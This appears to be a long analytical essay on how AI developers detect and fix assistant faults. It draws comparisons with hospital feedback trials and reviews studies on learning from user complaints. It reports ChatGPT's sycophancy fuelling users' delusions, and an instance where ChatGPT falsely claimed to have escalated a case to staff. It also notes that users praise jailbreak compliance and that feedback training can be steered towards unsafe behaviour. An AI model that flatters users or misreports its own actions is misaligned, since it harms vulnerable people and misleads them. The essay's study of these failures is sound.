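| New phone scripts inviting patients to an annual check-up | More appointments with each new version |

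Some of these failures reflect flaws in the test more than flaws in the programme. Researchers assigned 2,655 emergency patients to the health workers, but only 321 enrolled, so any benefit to those few would have been hard to detect. In the flu test, the software assigned each version of the alert to certain patients, but nearly all the nurses saw both versions because they look after many patients.

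Even the flawed flu test was useful, because researchers learned why it generated so many alerts: 91,168 over 3,941 patient-days, or about 23 per patient per day. The alert appeared in the operating theatre, where staff would not give a flu jab. It also kept returning after patients had refused, because nurses recorded refusals in a place that did not switch it off. A later redesign raised the vaccination rate and reduced the burden of alerts, according to NYU Langone's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab*.

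The phone scripts best illustrate a repeated cycle. In the original script, the caller said the practice wanted to make sure the patient's health needs were being met and their record was up to date, and 14.4% of patients made an appointment. An offer to help schedule the annual visit raised the rate only to 14.8%. The rate rose to 17.6% when the caller mentioned the check-up first. In the final version, the caller said the practice had noticed the patient had not been in that year and would like them to come back, and 23.2% made an appointment.

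Each round had only about 200 patients per version, so chance alone could explain any one of these steps, including the last. But a similar series of changes raised the appointment rate for children from 26% to 44%, which makes a run of luck less likely. Horwitz argues that statistical significance isn't always the right threshold for a decision, which seems fair when choosing which of two harmless sentences to read out.

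The smoking alert had more mixed results, because it changed treatment but changed billing far more. Of its three versions, one appealed to medical evidence, one to the hospital's priorities and one to the fact that doctors can bill for counselling. With the billing version, doctors acted on smoking at 32% of visits, compared with 23% before the test. They prescribed medication at 3.0% of visits, against 2.1% with the evidence version. They billed for counselling at 14.8%, against 0.6%.

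Then a doctor complained that the alert displayed a dollar sign so large that a patient had probably seen it. In a second round, the billing version led to action at 26% of visits. In a third, it led to action at 24% of visits with no picture, 20% with one picture and 18% with two. The best of these did only about as well as the old alert had before the experiments began. The researchers had estimated from the first round that the billing message would lead to prescriptions for 1,842 more patients a year, which now looks optimistic.

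### What NYU Langone changed

Finding out that something doesn't work is only part of the loop. After the result on phone calls, NYU Langone said that staff could rewrite the script or call only high-risk patients. Similarly, Horwitz and colleagues calculated that dropping the reminder letters would save $25,000 a year. Neither statement shows that a change was made.

Knowable Magazine's *Rapid experiments to improve health-care delivery* describes a later trial of other reminders at the hospital, with more than 20,000 patients. It tested phone calls on patients who had no online account with the hospital, and online messages on those who did. Patients who got a call booked appointments for 6.2% of their overdue care, against 0.05% for those who did not. Among patients with accounts, 13% of those who got a message scheduled needed care, against 1.1% of the rest. Calls helped most with patients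 whose past behaviour suggested they were least likely to book for themselves. Shortly afterwards, the hospital gave those patients priority for calls and sent many more online messages to everyone else. This loop did close, because the trial had measured how the reminders affected real patients.

The programme has since completed 47 trials in 16 departments. One tested a predictive model of the kind hospitals are supposed to monitor. Showing doctors the model's risk scores for patients with COVID-19 was safe but did not shorten hospital stays. NYU Langone would not have learned this by checking only whether the scores were accurate.

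Pierre Barker of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a nonprofit in Boston, told Knowable Magazine that he doubted the approach could achieve more than small gains, because each test changes one detail without addressing the underlying problem. Horwitz accepts that the vast majority of overdue care remained undone after the new reminders, but says they still led to thousands of services, some of which may have saved lives. Both are right, and small gains seem normal, judging by the figures for audit and feedback. *Learning health system strategies in the AI era* describes similar work at other health systems, including large randomized tests of messages about flu vaccination.

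### How far the comparison with AI holds

The hospital figures are not a reliable forecast of how well a correction to an AI assistant will work, because two of the major obstacles in health care, reluctant staff and incompatible records, hardly apply to an AI developer. The median gain of 2.7 points from audit and feedback largely reflects how hard it is to change the habits of busy professionals, whereas a developer can change how every copy of an assistant behaves by editing its system prompt. The developer also holds its conversations in one place and can run an A/B test on far more people than the 200 or so who heard each phone script.

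People still have to turn complaints into corrections, though, and the evidence on feedback may apply to them. If it does, a weekly chart of thumbs-down ratings for the whole product will achieve little, and it would help more to give a named engineer one serious fault and a plan for fixing it. The trials tested feedback to doctors, nurses and pharmacists, not software teams, so this is only a reasonable guess.

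Hospitals can find out what happened to their patients more easily than developers of AI assistants can find out what happened to their users. NYU Langone could look up whether a patient had come back within 30 days, but an assistant's developer usually doesn't learn what happens after a conversation ends. Suppose the assistant adds a forklift licence he doesn't have to a man's job application, and he doesn't notice. He may get the job, or an employer may catch the lie, but neither event appears in the developer's records. Programming is a partial exception, because the assistant can often see whether the code runs.

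Hospitals also start with more agreement about what counts as better. Horwitz and colleagues deliberately tested only ways of delivering care that medicine already accepts, so they didn't need to establish whether flu vaccination was beneficial. With an AI assistant, people often disagree about whether a reply is good. An A/B test can show that users prefer the gentler of two replies about a bad business plan, but not which reply served them better.

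But hospitals also measure what is convenient, so this advantage is smaller than it looks. Horwitz recommends choosing short-term outcomes that the hospital already collects, which is why the tests count appointments rather than cancers caught early. The patients with diabetes who prepared more questions ended up no healthier than the others, and the smoking alert mainly increased billing. If organizations with linked medical records rely on such stand-ins, developers who know much less about their users probably will too.

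The developer's speed also creates risk. NYU Langone tested its dollar sign in some of its clinics for four weeks, whereas a bad system prompt can reach every user of a product on the day it goes live. Models also change faster than medicine does. A good phone script should work for years, but a correction to an assistant may have to keep working in a new model within months, and ChatGPT's references to goblins soon returned. Hardly anyone in health care has studied how to make corrections last, so the field offers little guidance on this problem.

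The lesson that applies best to AI assistants is that sensible, well-meant routines often do nothing, and the people running them can't tell. A developer that adds a warning, a disclaimer or a suggestion to see a doctor is in the same position as NYU Langone with its letters. The message looks helpful, but without a comparison group nobody knows whether users act on it.

AI developers already use such comparisons to decide which version to release. NYU Langone also used them to test its improvement programmes, registering each test in advance on a public website and committing itself to report the result. A developer could test its corrections the same way by holding each one back from a random group of users for a few weeks, but some of those users would then meet a fault that the developer already knew how to fix. NYU Langone mostly avoided this by testing programmes that it didn't have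 enough staff to offer to everyone. A developer has no such shortage, because it can give a correction to every user at almost no extra cost.

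## Can users' reactions show a developer what to fix?

A developer can easily send a correction to every user, but it first has to find out what is wrong. Its main evidence is what users type and which feedback buttons they click, and most users don't click any.

### Too few clicks to find a rare fault

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of replies that get rated can be even lower. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied an assistant that Google's programmers use. Over nine weeks, 372 of them sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%.

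Users' reactions may be enough to track overall satisfaction, but they are little use for finding a rare fault. Suppose that 35 in every 100,000 turns contain a certain fault, a rate taken from OpenAI's work on simulating deployment, and that 0.1% of turns draw a reaction, the rate Meta has reported. A million turns would then contain 350 faulty ones, and 350 × 0.001 = 0.35 of those would draw a reaction. The developer would need nearly three million turns to expect one reaction to a faulty turn.

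This assumes that users react to the fault no more often than to anything else. If they were ten times as likely to react to it, a million turns would yield 3.5 reactions, which would still be hard to spot among the thousand or so reactions to other things.

Having more users produces more reactions to the fault but doesn't make them easier to find. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. If each message counts as a turn, the same rates give about 900 reactions to the fault every day. That is plenty to study, but someone has to find them among 2.6 million reactions, about one in every 2,900, and a thumbs-down does not show what the user objected to. A small company with a million turns a month would wait about three months for its first reaction to the fault.

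### Most failures pass without comment

Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how often an assistant fails and the user says nothing. They studied WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, contributed by users who got free access in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 of the English conversations, and it detected at least one in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The failure was plainly visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

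Often the user left without comment. In other cases the assistant answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant and the mismatch went unnoticed, or it confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. The man who sends off his job application without spotting the forklift licence would be one of these users.

The 79% figure includes conversations in which the user sent only one message and so never had a chance to object. These made up 63% of the sample, and among longer conversations the share of invisible failures falls to 50%. The labels may also be wrong, because they come from AI models. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases when both worked from a list of signals that AI models had already picked out of each conversation, but on only 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Even when the two models agree, both can be wrong.

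Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests to see whether their failures were also invisible. The new models failed much less often, and most of their failures were again invisible. But the second finding is true almost by design, because no users were there to react to the new answers. The lower failure rate is more informative, and it makes complaints scarcer. As a fault becomes rarer, a developer needs more traffic to collect the same number of complaints about it.

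### Complaints in the next message

Search engines made up for the shortage of ratings by learning from clicks, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* points out that many chat assistants get hardly any clicks. They do get the user's next message, which is often an implicit complaint.

Nam and colleagues had an AI model label the tone of every user message that followed an assistant's reply. The model labeled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, together more than 13 times the number that users had rated. Two people checked a sample, and their labels matched the model's in 75% of all cases and in 85% of those the model had labeled negative. The model often labeled pasted error messages as angry until the researchers had it skip them.

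*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried an earlier request again and included some feedback, while 1.25% were praise. Excluding opening messages raises the feedback share to 36%, and after the fifth turn it reaches 83%.

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi themselves read 34 conversations from WildChat and 74 from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. In LMSYS, feedback appeared in 43 of the 74 second messages and 24 of the 25 from the fifth onward. However, the LMSYS conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had already found to contain feedback.

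Feedback makes up from a tenth to more than nine tenths of follow-up messages, depending on the study. The studies differ in both their users and their definitions of feedback. Nam and colleagues counted only messages with an emotional tone, whereas Liu and colleagues also counted requests such as asking for a label on a graph's axis. A broad definition catches more real faults but also much more ordinary conversation. Conversations may also run long because they are going badly, in which case the richest feedback comes from an unusual group of users.

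Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a developer needs software to find the feedback in them. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this. It found 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably do much better. Still, training on a large number of conversations requires either automatic detection of this kind or a method that doesn't need it.

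### What praise rewards

Liu and colleagues also used a program that detects toxic language to score the requests users made before praising or criticizing the assistant. They took 1,000 requests of each kind from each collection, along with 1,000 random ones. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. When the researchers read some of these exchanges, they found users praising the assistant for going along with things it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it.

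The difference was small, and in WildChat the praised requests were the best written on average, so most praise is probably honest. But a developer that trained on all of it would also reward some of the assistant's worst behaviour.

Complaints look more trustworthy. Users were mostly objecting to poor answers rather than to refusals, which made up less than 3% of replies in every group and were no more common before a complaint than before praise.

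Users can still be wrong about which answers are poor. As Nam and colleagues note, a programmer may be annoyed by a correct reply they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

### Whose complaint is it?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The assistant should remember this for the rest of the conversation, but a developer who made every pasta recipe vegan would annoy nearly all other users.

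One study used an AI model to judge whether each of a set of real complaints should change the answer for all future users who ask the same question. Only 47.9% of the complaints met that standard. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's verdicts, disagreed with 7%, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split users' follow-up messages into separate points, because a single message can correct a fact, ask for an analogy and request an unrelated poem. In real conversations, about 19% of the points were fixes that any good answer would need, 43% were refinements that suit only some occasions, and 38% gave the model nothing reliable to learn. The 19% is lower than Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 47.9% partly because Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered only messages that a model had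 already classed as complaints, while Li and colleagues counted every point in a follow-up.

Users also want different things. Jin and colleagues estimated the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations and found that 36% favoured concise answers and 50% favoured long, informative ones. Users who are happy with the length of answers have no reason to say so, so a developer that shortens every answer because some users complained may well displease more people than it pleases.

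A complaint can also sound more personal than it is. "I don't have a forklift licence" is a fact about one man, but the lesson that the assistant shouldn't invent qualifications applies to everyone. Somebody has to work that out from the letter and the request. A program that sorts complaints by their wording could easily file this one under personal preferences and leave the fault unfixed.

### Do corrections lead to better answers?

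If users' corrections are informative, a model that sees them should write better answers than one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues tested this on requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. For each request, they had GPT-4o-mini write one new answer from the request alone and another after reading the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two small, older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on one set of new answers or the other.

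They tested the results on MTBench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which collects longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

| Test and model | Before training | New answers written without the complaint | New answers written with the complaint |
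|---|---|---|---|
| MTBench, Vicuna | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MTBench, Mistral | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on MTBench but hurt on WildBench, where Vicuna finished below its starting point. Complaints from LMSYS conversations made little difference on MTBench and again lowered both WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who write detailed requests generally mean what they say, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

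Simply rewarding answers that users had praised and penalizing those they had criticized gave mixed results. This lowered Vicuna's WildBench score whichever collection the feedback came from.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the corrections are good and the grading is at fault. They damaged answers on purpose so that they knew exactly what was wrong with each one. In one example, they took a database command for deleting inactive accounts and removed the part that limited it to those accounts, so it would have deleted every account. Two models then tried to improve each damaged answer, with or without a short message from a simulated user.

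When the message explained the mistake, the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 95.6% of the answers, up from 86.3% with no message. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, went from 49.2% to 80.8%. Even a message containing little more than "Wrong" raised the rate by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

In a repeat of the test on 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

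### What an AI judge misses

Next, an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the complaint. The most informative cases are those in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, because one choice is then correct. On the real complaints, the judge preferred the fixed answer in 54% of these cases for the smaller model and 34% for the larger one, which is worse than choosing at random.

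Style partly explains this result. The judge tended to favour revisions that polished an answer's tone or layout. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues classified the changes, they found that revisions written without feedback more often did this, while those written with feedback more often changed the substance.

The judge also tended to miss the same faults as the model it was judging. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of answers from the weaker Qwen model, with one correct answer in each pair. It chose the correct answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the same damaged answer without help, but only 72.2% when it had needed the user's message. This makes sense, because a judge that doesn't detect a fault can't credit an answer for removing it.

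This is a problem for developers that use AI judges to find faults in conversations and to check repairs. A judge about as capable as the assistant will be weakest at finding the faults that the developer most needs users to reveal. Potts and Sudhof could rely on Claude Opus 4.6 partly because it is far more capable than the 2023 models whose answers it checked. As they acknowledge, a company that monitors its newest model doesn't have this advantage.

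The figures for real complaints are much less certain than those for damaged answers. An AI grader with access to the complaint labelled each revision by whether it fixed the problem, and human annotators checked a sample of the labels. Agreement between the grader and the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81 for damaged answers but only 0.24 for real complaints. Both the 89% and the choice of decisive cases therefore depend on a grader that people often disagreed with. The grading criteria also included whether a revision did what the user wanted, which favours a revision whose author had read the user's message.

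The damaged answers mostly avoid these problems, but even with them the judge picked the repaired answer in only 54.6% of the larger model's decisive cases. So the blind spot is real, though the 34% figure may make it look larger than it is.

It may also explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, since they too used AI to grade their answers. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model on them, so they haven't shown that a better judge would have reversed the WildBench result. Their evidence shows that a correct complaint can give a model information it would otherwise miss, but not how much of that information the model would retain after training.

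### How a complaint becomes a training signal

Training a model on a user's written complaint requires turning the complaint into numbers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) does this by running the model over its own answer a second time.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The method takes an answer that the model has already given and works out the probability of each token in it twice. The first time, the model sees only the original prompt. The second time, it also sees the user's follow-up, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The training signal for each token is the difference between the two logarithms:

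log p(token | prompt, follow-up) − log p(token | prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer. If the result is positive, the token looks like a better choice in hindsight, and training makes it more likely; a negative result makes it less likely.

In one example, a user asks "Is water wet?" and requests a YES or NO answer. The assistant says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user replies that they had said YES or NO only. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the token "water" had a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.06 with the complaint in the model's context. The signal is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, which strongly discourages the extra sentence. If "YES" goes from 0.80 to 0.84, its signal is about +0.05, so training barely changes it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct "YES".

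Researchers call this self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself. The method needs no reward model, and nobody has to decide beforehand which messages are complaints. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 × 4 is, the two sets of probabilities hardly differ, so the model learns almost nothing.

But the method doesn't distinguish reasonable demands from bad ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, it pushes the model towards whatever the user wants, and they warn that people could use it to steer a model towards misleading or unsafe behaviour. A user who insists that a correct answer is wrong would also produce a signal. If the model tends to give in during the conversation, training would teach it to give the wrong answer from the start.

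### Small gains, and a lot of filtering

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that other researchers had selected because it contained feedback. They then repeated the training with the same number of random WildChat conversations.

| Test | Before training | Conversations selected for feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
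| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and programming) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and with random conversations they mostly disappear. Still, not making the model worse is an achievement with data like this. Ordinary training, in which the model learns to imitate the answers in the logs, lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older models, and users had been dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations.

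The method worked far better for adapting to one person. When a simulated user liked short, casual answers, an AI judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. Adapting to individuals may be a good way to use the half of complaints that shouldn't change the assistant for everyone.

Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used a form of reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model rewrote its unsatisfactory answers using what the user had said next, and was then trained to prefer the rewrites to its first answers. An AI judge, asked to choose as the user would, compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. It preferred the untrained model's answers 32.5% of the time and the trained model's 52.0% of the time.

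Most of that improvement didn't come from the feedback. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing what users had said, the same procedure reached 46.3%, so the feedback added less than six points. Ten human participants also preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons. That suggests the improvement didn't just reflect an AI judge's preferences, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

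The results also depended heavily on discarding bad data. Training on the rewrites raised the win rate by more than 20 points with a filter, but by only 2.5 without one. Part of the filter was a reward model that threw out any rewrite it scored below the original. AI judges often overlook real corrections, so this step could well discard some of the most valuable ones.

Li and colleagues tried to use each kind of feedback differently by training two small add-ons to a model. One uses self-distillation to learn the fixes that any good answer would need. The other takes the finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a refinement. After training on real conversations, Ministral-14B followed instructions correctly on about 70% of the IFEval test, up from 66%, and its knowledge score barely changed.

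The second add-on's training had to include answers that required no change. When Li and colleagues removed those examples, the IFEval score dropped to 57.6%, well below the model's starting score. The add-on had learned to keep revising answers that were already fine. A developer that trains only on complaints takes a similar risk, since satisfied users rarely leave a record.

Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with the simulated feedback that many studies use. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Simulated users gave such feedback for 97.0% of tasks and real users for 50.4%. After matching for the type of task, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%. Results with simulated users therefore probably overstate how well these methods would work with real ones. For example, Jin and colleagues raised their model's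 average score on reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8, but their simulated users worked from a list of mistakes that human experts had already identified.

### When a model keeps learning from thanks

All of this training lasted one or two rounds, or a few hundred or thousand exchanges with simulated users. A deployed assistant that learned from its users would keep training for months, and each version would produce the conversations that trained the next. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations of this process, some lasting a simulated year. In most of them, a very small model did shopping tasks for simulated users by day and was trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded.

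When the true outcome determined which attempts counted, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model graded its own work using the user's comments, its score in the year-long runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate model, which never changed, read users' reactions. This failed badly once the simulated users became polite. One user wanted loafers, got nothing, and still thanked the assistant warmly for its efforts, which the separate model scored as a complete success. In three of the five runs, the shopping model almost stopped buying anything after a single night of learning from one to three such failures.

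A later version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%, and four of its five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. But clear approval was rare, so the model got about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when it learned from true outcomes. By day 60, those four runs' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Nearly all of the lessons were correct, and Kongsilp doesn't know why performance declined.

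The last experiment was set in customer service, where customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. Many sincerely thanked it when it hadn't. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the cases it passed on as successes were failures. In the runs with the larger of two small models, the share of test tasks completed fell from 23% to 4%. The customers' mistakes do not explain the whole drop, because the share also fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes. Most of those successes were airline tasks, and the model got worse at other work.

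These were tiny models with simulated users, and they had so few lessons that one bad example could make up most of a night's training. A large developer would still have to worry about customers being polite in general, though not about any single polite customer, because collecting more conversations doesn't cancel out errors that all go in the same direction.

Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and otherwise adding evidence such as a later return or cancellation. The job applicant knows whether he has a forklift licence, so under this rule a developer can trust his verdict on that. If the assistant had instead misdescribed the employer's visa rules, his thanks would be weak evidence that the answer was correct.

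## Where do warnings get lost inside an organization?

Some users write to the company, describe the harm and offer the transcripts. This is clearer than a thumbs-down or a thank-you to the assistant, and nobody has to infer a verdict from the user's tone. Even so, someone must receive the warning (intake), judge how serious it is (triage), take responsibility for it (ownership), find the cause (diagnosis) and choose what to do (decision).

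A problem can go unaddressed because an organization never looks for it, fails to pass a warning on, or leaves the warning with people who could act but don't. The remedy depends on which of these has happened, since better detection won't help a company whose reports sit with the wrong team.

### What hospitals do after harming a patient

Hospitals have systems for staff to report injuries and mistakes, so that the hospital can prevent similar ones. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked how well this works in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025. The office had already identified harm among 770 patients discharged in October 2018, all on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. It then asked the hospitals what they had done about that harm.

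According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 cases of harm. The hospitals had no record of 49% of the cases in any reporting or surveillance system, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. They had definitely recorded the other 94 cases (35%), and 48 of these had enough information for follow-up. Hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes in response to 11, such as training staff or watching more closely for similar events.

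If those 48 cases were typical, about 8% of the harm led to a change (0.35 × 11/48), or 12% if hospitals had recorded all the unclear cases. The share of closed loops is probably lower, since some changes may not have worked.

Most cases were lost before anyone looked for a cause. Hospitals changed something after about two-thirds of their investigations, although with only 17 investigations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. In the machine learning literature that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, the reported difficulties came mostly after detection, but those sources covered systems that somebody was already monitoring.

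In 46% of the missed cases, staff didn't think that what had happened counted as harm. Hospitals gave similar reasons for not investigating: nobody could have prevented the harm, it was a known complication of the treatment, or staff already knew the cause and had dealt with it. Any of these can be a sensible judgement about one patient. But a known complication that happens twice as often as it should is a serious problem, and a hospital can't notice it without recording the cases. Support staff at an AI company can make the same mistake if they dismiss every false answer because chatbots are known to get things wrong.

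Hospitals were no more likely to record serious harm than temporary harm. Actively looking for harm seems to have made more difference than its severity. Reviews of medical records uncovered 54% of the recorded cases, and real-time monitoring of patients uncovered 40%.

That also makes it hard to say how much hospitals have improved. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found in 2012 that incident reporting systems captured an estimated 14% of harm. That figure covers those systems alone, while the newer one, which TechTarget describes as progress, includes other kinds of surveillance.

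Hospitals also failed to pass on much of what they knew. HHS OIG calculated in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded cases to outside bodies, but they reported five.

The inspector general's own warnings have also had little effect. The office's recommendations to federal agencies included agreeing on a common definition of harm and holding hospitals to existing safety requirements. Its tracker lists none of the recommendations as implemented, and the office closed the one on safety requirements in November 2025 without any action.

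### What OpenAI was looking for in early 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a rush of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed these events for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails had brought the new behaviour to the company's attention.

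Intake worked unusually well, because the warning reached the top of the company within days or weeks and the chief executive passed it on. The next step was to find out how many such conversations there were, but OpenAI wasn't set up to do that. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it couldn't tell whether the people who emailed were a few unusual cases or a small sample of a very large group.

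In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month as they used it daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because people who are already lonely or unwell may use it more, but it gave OpenAI some reason to watch heavy users.

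In April, OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, which its own testers had doubted. It restored the late-March version, which Altman also described as too sycophantic. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August, about five months after the emails. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested it found it better at recognizing mental health problems but still poor at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, replied that OpenAI had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The company also now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

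OpenAI missed the problem mainly because it wasn't looking for it, which it later corrected. People were hurt in the meantime. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died.

### Allan Brooks tries to report a fault

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks, in about 300 hours of conversation, it convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments, and it helped him write to security agencies to warn them. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case against OpenAI, he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He came to doubt it after Google's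 Gemini told him the chance that his discoveries were real was close to zero.

Brooks then tried to tell OpenAI, starting with ChatGPT itself. It replied that it had escalated the conversation and that staff would review it as a high-severity incident, but it had no way to do this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained a new ability. OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Fortune). A false confirmation like this is worse than no reporting channel, because someone who believes he has reported a problem may not try again.

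Brooks tried again by emailing the support team, describing the psychological effects and offering the transcripts. The complaint alleges that he had to send several emails before a person answered. That person wrote that his experience revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". But according to Adler, most replies were generic or irrelevant, including advice on personalization settings, and support staff did not escalate the case to Trust & Safety, the team that handles dangerous uses of the product.

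The complaint presents only Brooks's side, but Adler's account agrees with it on the main point. At least one employee understood how serious the problem was, and the warning seems to have gone no further. If someone had compared Brooks's emails with the ones Altman received in March, they might have recognized the same fault in both.

OpenAI also had software that could have raised the alarm without Brooks's help. Adler ran some of the company's own classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on the transcripts. In one conversation, they flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for over-validating Brooks and 86% for unwavering agreement. Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

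The percentages varied between conversations, and how damning they are depends partly on how often the same classifiers flag ordinary ones. If the classifiers flagged most of what ChatGPT wrote that spring, they couldn't have singled out Brooks, but they could have shown that the model generally flattered users.

OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the assistant's responses to people in distress, with help from mental health experts. That may well be true, but a correction to the model doesn't explain why his emails produced no result.

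In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI asks staff to speak up about anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to customers. The policy sets out escalation paths and forbids retaliation. In Brooks's case, the support agent had already described the failure in writing to a customer, so fear doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. A clear route to the right team would have been more useful than protection from retaliation, provided that support staff treated a customer's complaint as a concern the policy covers.

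### A ban that lasted a day

In August 2025, OpenAI deactivated a man's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". It upheld the ban, then reversed it a day later. His former girlfriend describes what followed in *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026), a sworn statement she filed with a lawsuit against the company.

By her account, the man had become convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea with ChatGPT's help. After she urged him to get help, he used ChatGPT to write psychological reports about her and sent them to her friends and colleagues. He also copied her on emails to OpenAI's Trust & Safety team that, in her view, showed he was unwell. On 13 November she reported his harassment to OpenAI. The company replied, but she says he evidently kept his access. He then threatened her repeatedly, and police arrested him in January 2026.

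This is one person's account, signed before any hearing, and she gives no reason for OpenAI's reversal of the ban. The weapons flag may have been a false alarm that a reviewer was right to overturn. But a man with no interest in weapons can still be dangerous to someone he knows, and a reviewer who checks only whether the flag was correct would miss that.

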